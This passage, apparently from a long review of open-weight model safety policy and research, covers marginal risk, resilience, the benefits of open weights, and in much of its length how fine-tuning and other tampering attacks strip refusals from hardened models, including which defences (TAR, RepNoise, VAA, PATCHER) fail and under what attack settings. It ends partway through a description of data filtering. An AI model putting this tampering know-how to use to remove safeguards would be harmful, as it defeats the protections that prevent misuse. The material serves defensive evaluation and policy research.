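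Without such rules, each developer has to estimate what withholding its own model would achieve. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends writing down that estimate before a release. The developer would list the groups affected, how likely each is to obtain the capability with and without the release, the period the decision covers, and what would lead the developer to reconsider.

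## The case for placing safeguards outside the model

Hardening and release control both depend on what a developer does before publication. Other researchers and companies would leave most safeguards to the firms that host models or build products on them, law enforcement, suppliers of dangerous materials, and the people who defend computer systems. On this view, a rival developer's release matters less, because a spam filter or a check on DNA orders works the same way whichever model the attacker used.

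### Misuse depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the main argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on what the user will do with the answer, and the model has no access to that information. Their leading example is phishing, in which a fraudster's message lures people to a malicious page or attachment. The message itself is an ordinary email with a deadline and a link, and the fraudster need not show the model where the link leads. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

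This objection would hold even if nobody could remove a model's refusals, because a fraudster can ask for an ordinary email, which the model wouldn't refuse to write.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to this argument for child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed sexual images of people made without their consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented. A developer can still make its model refuse all nude images, which they consider a worthwhile sacrifice, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. So the case for a safeguard in the model depends on how much legitimate use it would block. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe similarly argues that some protections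 belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

The argument may also weaken as models take on longer tasks. An agent that sends the messages, runs the fake page and collects the passwords carries out nearly all of a fraud, rather than a tiny part such as writing one email. Even so, the same actions can be legitimate, because companies hire testers to attack their own systems in much the same way.

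Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. Stanford HAI (2024) similarly suggested that the best places to act against non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material may be downstream of the weights. Companies that host models can also help, since many people run open-weight models on rented machines. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. An investigator who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model assessing a single request. However, monitoring by hosts doesn't cover people who run models on their own hardware.

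### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already cause with other models and tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step method for assessing it, adapted from computer security. They applied the method to two examples, using the evidence available in early 2024.

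| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models | Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws | People already used photo editors and face-swapping tools |
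| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms that take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | The researchers knew of no successful malicious use of open-weight models | Non-experts could now make images of a specific person, and there were documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk | Defenders could use the same models and knew their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on phones and laptops |
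| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People would go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws and considerable for making sexual images, so the method doesn't always favour openness. The fourth step also requires the analyst to choose a baseline, which can be what is already available or a closed-weight release of the same model. An analyst who chooses the closed release must account for the weaknesses of its safeguards.

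The researchers applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that the method cannot settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh harms against benefits, and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of.

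The framework is compatible with hardening. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson helped write both the framework and the 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues, which calls for more research on tamper resistance. An analyst could treat a hardened model as one more defence at the fifth step and ask what it adds.

The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, assessed marginal risk in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which President Biden had commissioned. After considering 332 public comments, it concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government to track the risks, measure how quickly open-weight models caught up with closed-weight ones, and be ready to limit access. It also acknowledged a problem with waiting, because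 the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had built or released the dangerous model.

### From marginal risk to resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their emphasis since 2024, when they and their co-authors stressed how little evidence there was of added risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they accept that AI could give hackers the advantage and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be "at real risk". But they argue that governments cannot contain these abilities for long, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed-weight ones. To delay their spread for more than a short time, governments would have to license models and control what researchers and companies may share.

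Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which was already their main answer to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. This includes paying people to report flaws in the software of hospitals and utilities, screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI so that others can close the gaps they find. They cite the early internet as a precedent. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and defenders responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster patching, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that, for a time, teenagers could bring down major websites. The precedent is less comforting for biology, where an equally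 painful transition could kill many people.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees that long-term restriction would fail but criticises advocates of openness who stop at that point. Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains that once someone has reached a given level of AI ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She calls the time before that ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines and prepare the operators of critical infrastructure. The buffer exists partly because developers keep their most advanced models private, so her approach needs some release control, and she supports delaying open releases. She warns that the approach could still fail if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better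 at hacking.

Some security specialists think open-weight models will soon make powerful hacking abilities widely available. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer reserve these abilities for well-meaning users. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* accordingly recommends that Congress fund security work by small businesses, local utilities and the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software.

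The weakness of this programme is that it may not be carried out. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, that the US government is not known for doing this well, and that federal action has been underwhelming. They present the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage, but in their earlier essay they acknowledged that defences outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society" while developers keep the profits from beneficial uses. A developer that publishes a dangerous model on the grounds that society can defend itself is relying on other people to pay for defences that may not exist yet. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues, however, that restricting models may draw money and attention away from building those defences.

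### What open weights offer

Supporters of this view also think open-weight models do a great deal of good. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined later, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Many of those involved have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed-weight ones. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

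Private hosting is probably the least disputed benefit of open-weight models. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. It can also adapt the model to its work and keep using it if the developer changes its prices or retires the product.

Open weights also help independent researchers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and need continued access to the same model to check earlier results. Safety measures can get in the way of research. One group used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic comments, which most closed-weight services would suppress. But to find out where a model's biases came from, researchers also need its training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold.

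One argument for open-weight models is that they increase competition by giving customers an alternative. OpenAI's Dean Ball warned that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds that customers who switch to a free model have decided that the best closed-weight model isn't worth its price. Kapoor and colleagues, however, found in 2024 that the economic benefits were largely undocumented, and they doubted that open weights would reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

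Supporters also argue that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. After the July 2026 break-in, for example, Hugging Face staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents, but the commercial services they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Hugging Face adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted services. Those services could have avoided the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, though they would still block a victim who lacked such approval in an emergency.

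The Chinese developer Moonshot makes the broader claim, reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), that open-weight models let a wider range of organisations check their own code for weaknesses and fix them, even in ageing systems that hardly anyone maintains. This is plausible, since a small organisation may be unable to afford an expert review. But finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it, and neglected systems often have nobody to do so. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* observes that new models have sped up the discovery of flaws, but repairs have not kept pace. Moonshot made its claim while announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from which it had removed hacking data.

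Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the open letter, including its points about access and customers' control, and says his company has never sought a ban on open-weight models. He disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release. These tests would return part of the burden of safety to the developer.

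### Objections to hardening

Many people who favour external safeguards also think that hardening itself does harm. Their most practical complaint is that it takes knowledge away from people who need it. A doctor may have to recognise the effects of a nerve agent, a biologist may study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine, and a security team has to understand an attack to stop it. Data filtering can also remove more than the developer intended. Casper and colleagues note that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents.

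Defenders of hardening can reply that the loss need not affect everyone equally. A doctor needs to know the symptoms and treatment of poisoning, not how to manufacture the poison, so a precise filter could leave most medical knowledge intact. A virologist also has colleagues, journals and a laboratory to fill the gaps, whereas a novice attacker has few of these. This argument is weaker for security staff, who may need the same knowledge an attacker would use, and whose employers may have no other expert to ask.

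Some critics also object on political grounds that hardening lets a few developers decide what everyone else may learn from AI. Kapoor and colleagues value open-weight models partly because people who disagree with a developer's rules can change them. Tamper resistance aims to make some of those changes difficult. If many products depend on the same few models, one company's judgement about a dangerous subject will affect users in countries and professions it knows little about.

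However, developers can't avoid making such choices. They already select the text a model learns from and reject much of it, usually with little explanation. Leaving a subject out of one model doesn't remove it from libraries or prevent another developer from including it. Publishing the filtering rules would let outsiders dispute them. This answer is convincing while developers make different choices, but much less so if they all exclude the same subjects or a government decides what to exclude.

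Finally, critics worry that calling a model safe gives false assurance. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests that people believe models can be made safe partly because it is convenient to believe so. Companies could then certify a model before release, and courts would know whom to blame if it failed. Buyers have little evidence to check such a claim against. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four testing practices the paper proposed, and most followed none.

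With better tests and more modest claims, developers could reduce the danger that hardening misleads people without abandoning it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considers it far too early to dismiss hardening. External safeguards can also mislead people. A rule requiring companies to screen DNA orders offers little protection if some suppliers ignore it, and a plan to repair hospital software offers none until someone carries it out.

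## Whether trained refusals can be made to survive modification

Anyone can test a developer's claim that an open-weight model's refusals are durable by downloading the model and fine-tuning it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, and most did well in their inventors' own experiments. They have usually done much worse when other people trained the protected models for longer, on different data, or several times.

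### Blocking the attack or spoiling its result

Someone who fine-tunes a model for misuse needs it to be both willing and able to help. Zloczower and colleagues sort the fifteen defences in their survey by which of these the developer tries to prevent. Twelve are what they call anchoring defences, which are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, called self-destruction defences, allow that learning but are meant to make it ruin the model's general ability.

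Both strategies work through a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it does at a task. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. Harmful loss is low when the model readily predicts answers that fulfil harmful requests, and capability loss is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. An attacker trains the model to lower harmful loss. An anchoring defence is meant to keep harmful loss high despite this training, while a self-destruction defence is meant to make capability loss rise as harmful loss falls. Henderson and colleagues called their early method "self-destructing", but it counts as anchoring here because it tries to keep harmful loss high.

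A developer also needs the released model to refuse harmful requests and do useful work. All fifteen defences therefore include an alignment loss, the sum of a safety loss (low when the model refuses harmful requests) and the capability loss. The defences differ in what else the developer does, and Zloczower and colleagues find four recurring formulas, which they call loss templates.

| Template | What the developer trains the model to do | Examples | Where the protection runs out |
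|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Stay safe when something disturbs its weights or internal activity slightly | Vaccine, VAA | Beyond the size of disturbance used in training |
| Information removal | Produce meaningless internal activity in response to harmful requests | RepNoise | When further training rebuilds meaningful activity |
| Look-ahead | Give a good result after a simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Beyond the length and kind of attack simulated |
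| Coupling trap | Get worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at harmful ones | SEAM, SDD | When further training breaks the link |

A robust-basin defence treats fine-tuning as a single change of limited size to the model's weights. During training, the developer searches for the change within that limit that would do the most damage, and adjusts the weights so that the model would behave safely even after it. But fine-tuning makes many small changes, often in much the same direction, and enough of them can move the weights outside the range in which the model behaves safely.

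RepNoise, an information-removal defence, trains a model so that harmful requests produce internal activity close to random noise. Without this defence, such requests produce patterns of activity that an attacker's training can build on. If the defence worked completely, the attacker would have to teach the model the harmful behaviour from scratch.

The two coupling traps work differently. With SEAM, the developer arranges the weights so that changes that improve harmful answers tend to worsen ordinary ones. With SDD, the developer trains the model to answer harmful questions fluently but irrelevantly, for instance by responding to a request for a weapon with unrelated benign advice. To get harmful answers, an attacker has to undo this habit, and SDD is designed so that doing so damages the model's general ability to follow instructions.

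### Rehearsing the attack

Look-ahead is the most general of the templates, and it includes TAR, which several other groups have since tested. The developer minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*ₐ(θ) + λ*R*(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; *D*ₕ).

The symbols mean:

- **θ** = the weights the developer is adjusting.
- ***L*(θ)** = the total loss that the developer's training tries to reduce.
- ***L*ₐ(θ)** = the alignment loss, which keeps the unmodified model safe and useful.
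- ***D*ₕ** = a set of harmful requests, each with an answer that fulfils it.
- **SimAttack** = a simulated attack, usually a short run of fine-tuning on *D*ₕ.
- **θ′** = the weights the model would have after that attack.
- ***R*(θ′)** = a penalty for an outcome the developer doesn't want in the attacked model.
- **λ** = a number that sets how much the penalty counts against everything else.

The choice of *R* determines the strategy. The defence is anchoring if the developer penalises an attacked model for being harmful, and self-destruction if the developer penalises it for still being useful. CTRAP uses self-destruction, training the simulated attacked model to reply to ordinary conversation with only an error message.

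Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to harden the refusals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, roughly as follows.

1. They started with a model that already refused harmful requests.
2. The training program made a copy and fine-tuned it for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
3. It measured how strongly the attacked copy still preferred refusing to complying. This is the penalty *R*.
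4. It worked out which small change to the weights would have made the copy refuse more, and made that change to the original.
5. It also adjusted the original to keep its predictions on ordinary text accurate and its internal activity close to that of the starting model.
6. It discarded the copy and repeated the process, 100 times in all.

The fourth step is a shortcut. Finding the ideal change would require tracing how each original weight affects the result through all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far too much computing. TAR relies instead on the assumption that a change that helps the attacked copy will also help the original. This is reasonable when the two sets of weights are close together, but becomes less reliable as the attack gets longer.

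When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR for unlearning, the choice of penalty mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. With that penalty, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps but then fell, and the attack succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked copy to make its next-word predictions as uncertain as possible. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any point in its 64 steps.

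### What TAR's makers claimed

TAR's best results came from unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity questions, the original model scored 70.5% and the protected one 28.1%. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2%, while the score recovered to 61.3% with the best of the other methods. The protection reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions of the protected model.

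The results for refusals were much weaker. In tests by TAR's developers, a standard set of attempts to extract harmful answers after tampering succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

The TAR paper's claims about unlearning also became weaker. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, after tests against 28 simulated adversaries. The version that Tamirisa and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2025 conference claims only "hundreds of steps" and describes up to 26 adversaries, most of which trained for 500 steps.

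### Repeating the original experiments

Qi and colleagues had reason to hope that such defences would work, since one of them, Peter Henderson, had led the early work on self-destructing models. They chose to test RepNoise and TAR because each method's developers had stated clearly what kind of attack it should survive, and they mostly used attacks of that kind.

The RepNoise researchers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but their program always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and data but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the most successful attack made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one given the same treatment. The published figures were within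 the range of the new results, so the original experiment was accurate, but it recorded only one of a wide range of possible outcomes.

TAR's unlearning failed in a similar way. Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported that two of three attacks had no effect and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the original model's. An attacker who fails can start again from the same file and keep only the run that works, so the best of several runs is a better measure of the danger than the average.

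Another problem is that the first TAR paper's main results gave a mean across 28 adversaries. Qi and colleagues point out that in the biology tests, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. A defence can do well on average against many similar attacks and still fail completely against one that its makers didn't include.

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR hadn't removed the knowledge. When they fine-tuned the protected model on material that its makers had wanted it to retain, its biosecurity score largely recovered. This material contained none of the information the model was supposed to have lost, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With an earlier public version of the TAR model, asking the questions in a conversational format and reading the whole reply raised the score from about 25% to more than 45% without any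 training. A later version fixed this weakness but became overcautious about harmless biology.

Part of TAR's resistance seems to have come from a side effect. In the attacks it blocked, the attacker's training became unstable in the first few steps and damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues trained more steadily, most of the protection disappeared. Tamirisa and colleagues had found a similar fault in the earlier penalty, where the attacker recovered after an early setback.

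Qi and colleagues tested TAR only as an unlearning method, because they considered its reported benefit for refusals marginal. Their experiments overturned RepNoise's claim about refusals more directly. Qi and colleagues did not show that either method was worthless, and they accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases.

### Searching for the worst case

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely, while *TamperBench* compares many models under the same conditions. Earlier papers were difficult to compare because each chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal activity as it ran.

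For every combination of model and tampering, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. A separate model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The search rejected any result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth of its original score. This limit matters because a broken model can appear dangerous even though it would be little help to anyone. When the researchers removed the limit, one model's harmfulness score was highest after its accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%.

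Even with the limit in place, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The unhardened models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, about the same as or higher than the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families.

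Of the five hardened versions, TAR's reduced the worst score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But its accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the unhardened model. Some of this gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer that released this model would have given up more than half of the measured ability for a modest gain in resistance.

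The researchers then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On the two models that had already received safety training, four of the defences changed the average score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 compared with no defence. Two others severely damaged the Llama models' general knowledge without preventing the attacks. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

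Some of these defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful training data. They tuned two defences to resist attacks of this kind. Booster cut the harmfulness score of one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of another only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut the score of a third model from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, the same tuned defences all let the score reach at least 0.82, so they helped only against an attacker with few harmful examples and few training steps.

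These results apply to refusals, and *TamperBench* does not test models whose developers left dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Its harmfulness score also covers many ordinary harmful requests, so a high score shows that a model will comply, not that it has expert knowledge of weapons.

### Continuing the attack

The most damaging settings in *TamperBench* came from a wide search. Zloczower and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to search at all by keeping the attack the same and changing only how long it lasted. Each run trained a protected model for three passes through a set of 9,000 harmful questions and answers. The researchers measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points during training and gave an unprotected copy the same training for comparison. They tried every pairing of the six defences and four models at three training speeds.

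All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale like the one in *TamperBench*, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs the increase began before the model had seen all the examples once, at about the same stage as in the unprotected model. On Llama-3.1, at the fastest training speed, the six protected versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected version at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end.

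However, an attacker doesn't necessarily get a useful model. Vaccine clearly failed to protect Llama-2, because harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's score on ordinary questions improved. VAA did better on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, and the capability score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The questions were multiple choice, so the attack left the model close to guessing. Some of the 72 rises in harmfulness therefore pose little practical danger.

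The one real exception was VAA on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any training speed. VAA belongs to the robust-basin template and gives extra training to the safety examples that a model is most likely to forget under attack. But the protected Zephyr started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version, and fell to 0.378 after training at the fastest speed. VAA also did not hold on the other three models. One success among 24 combinations of model and defence is a reason to study VAA and Zephyr further, but it gives developers little reason to rely on VAA for other models.

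The experiment's limitations could make the defences look weaker or stronger than they are. Zloczower and colleagues did each run only once, although Qi and colleagues had shown how much repeated runs can differ. The six defences did not include TAR or any information-removal method. One defence had to be adapted from unlearning to refusals, which may partly explain its failure. On the other hand, the attack was a plain one that did not exploit the weaknesses of any particular defence, whereas a determined attacker could try several approaches and choose the best.

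### Losing refusals by accident

*TamperBench* found that harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 across the two harmless kinds of training. These figures again come from the worst settings found in a search, so a company that adapts a model with ordinary settings may well see a smaller change.

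Hardening does not reliably prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model hardened with RepNoise on just 100 examples with no harmful content, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions, even though RepNoise had reportedly withstood thousands of harmful examples. However, other researchers had assembled those 100 examples specifically to weaken safeguards, so a hundred routine customer-service conversations might have much less effect.

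One hardened model in *TamperBench* did show some benefit. It was trained with CRL, a method that teaches a model to keep its internal activity on harmful requests distinct from its activity on harmless ones. After harmless fine-tuning, it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85. CRL did not protect against attackers in this test, but it might still be useful to a company that wants to keep its model's refusals intact through harmless fine-tuning.

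Qi and colleagues consider this kind of protection worthwhile progress, provided that developers say clearly what it is for. It is also easier to achieve, because a company adapting a model for its own customers doesn't keep training until the safeguard fails. Booster's results against a small proportion of harmful data suggest that hardening could help here too, since a company's training data may contain a few harmful examples that nobody noticed.

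### Longer rehearsals

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a look-ahead defence called PATCHER. TAR simulates a new 64-step attack for every change to the model, so the compute it needs would grow quickly with longer attacks. PATCHER simulates a longer attack and reuses the result many times.

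In the main experiments, the training program attacked a copy of the model for 300 steps and recorded how far each weight had moved. These movements form what the paper calls an attack vector, δ. The program then made 1,000 small changes to the original model, each intended to reduce

α*L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α)*L*(θ),

where *L* is the loss on safe replies to harmful requests, θ is the model's current weights, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the model refuse even after someone has added the attack vector to its weights, and the second makes it refuse in its normal state. The researchers gave the terms equal weight. After 1,000 changes the program simulated a new attack, and it went through the whole cycle 15 times.

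The paper also offers a mathematical reason for longer simulations. Like TAR, PATCHER uses an approximation to decide how to change the weights. If σ is the relative error in that approximation, then for small training steps

σ ≤ η[*M*₋*T* + *M*₊*G*(*T* − *S*)] + smaller terms.

Here *T* is the number of steps in the real attack, *S* is the number in the simulated one, and η is the step size. *M*₋ and *M*₊ limit how abruptly the slopes of the harmful and safe losses can change, and *G* limits how steep the harmful loss can be relative to the safe one. As *S* approaches *T*, the second term shrinks to zero, so a simulation closer in length to the real attack allows a more accurate defence.

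The first term grows with the length of the real attack, even if the developer has simulated that length exactly, and improvement is guaranteed only if σ is below 1. The formula also assumes that the developer knows the attacker's data and step size. So it explains why longer simulated attacks help against real attacks of a given length, but it guarantees no protection against an attacker who trains for much longer.

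In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. This was far longer than the 300-step simulation used to prepare the defence. The table shows how often the model then gave a fully harmful answer on one set of test requests.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
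|---|---|---|
| Same collection that the developer used to simulate attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| A different collection | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A third collection | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER helped a lot when the attacker's data resembled the developer's, but very little on this measure when the attacker used the third collection. On other test requests, it helped somewhat more against the third collection, reducing harmful answers from 71.1% to 57.3% on one set. The defence weakened as the attacker used more examples. Increasing the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps improved the defence rapidly, but further increases helped less and less.

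More computing can reduce harmful answers further. When the program simulated a new attack after every 200 changes, the rate of harmful answers in one test fell from 18.2% to 8.8%. The standard version took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, which most developers could afford because safety training is a small part of the cost of a model. PATCHER did not noticeably harm the model's ability to learn mathematics from later fine-tuning, and it made the model harder to manipulate through prompts. The paper reports that the method also works on models with up to eight billion parameters.

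PATCHER is better evidence for progress than TAR's refusal results, because the reduction is much larger and the attack lasted longer. But four-fifths of the training data in its main test was harmless, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used only harmful examples. The comparison with TAR also needs some caution, because TAR did far worse than ordinary safety training in the PATCHER experiments, with harmful answers at 91.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues had found a modest improvement, so the same method can look helpful or harmful depending on who sets it up and how. PATCHER's figures could change as much when other groups test it.

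There may also be a limit to what defences that slow down harmful training can achieve. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes its findings on these methods as "fundamental limits" that may rule out some approaches to open-weight safety. It recommends that researchers turn to cryptographic methods or changes to the architecture of models, meaning the way their parts fit together. A mathematical limit applies only to methods that meet its assumptions, so the paper does not prove that durable refusals are impossible. It does make it less likely that researchers will achieve them through further small improvements to methods that slow harmful training.

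### A test that would show durable resistance

Computer security researchers had already learned over twenty years to distrust defences that pass one fixed test. Specialists in attacks on image classifiers, for example, recommend doubling the length of an attack to check that it doesn't become more successful. Zloczower and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning. A tester would plot harmfulness and capability as training continues, for both the protected model and an unprotected one under the same attack. The two models' harmfulness curves eventually meet if the protection only slows the attack, but stay apart each time the tester doubles the amount of training if the protection is durable.

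Besides training for a long time, the tester would need to search for the most effective settings, as *TamperBench* did, and repeat the best attacks several times. Some runs should use harmful examples from sources the developer never saw, and others should use only harmless data. The tester should judge the defence by its worst result among the runs that leave the model useful. Capability tests should include questions that were not used to tune the defence, because Zloczower and colleagues chose their versions of the defences partly using the same questions they later used to measure capability.

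Tests of trained refusals should cover more than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* finds that defences built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against changes that need no training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) explains that prompt-only tests establish just a minimum for how badly a model can behave, and cannot measure the realistic risks of a model whose weights are public.

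No finite test can prove that refusals will last forever, so a developer should report how much modification they withstood in testing. Qi and colleagues suggest following the example of burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The safe can still be opened, but a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is long enough. A similar rating for an AI model would include the computing power, data and expertise that testers used without managing to remove the refusals, and how much ability the model lost by being protected.

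The rating would also need to come from people who didn't build the defence. According to *TamperBench*, inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. To support a decision to publish a dangerous model, a defence would have to hold against outside testers at budgets a serious attacker could afford, and on more than one family of models, without making the models much less capable. None of the defences in these studies has done so.

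## Whether a model can be kept ignorant of dangerous knowledge

Data filtering is meant to ensure that an attacker who removes a model's refusals must still teach it the dangerous subject. The value of filtering depends on how much teaching that takes and whether the attacker can avoid it.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on the same text, except for what they filtered out. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with many more scientific papers.

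The researchers wanted to remove biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Their full filter has two stages:

1. **Keyword list.** A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, and the researchers kept 6,178 of them. A program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the training data.
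2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program removed documents that scored above a threshold and kept the others.

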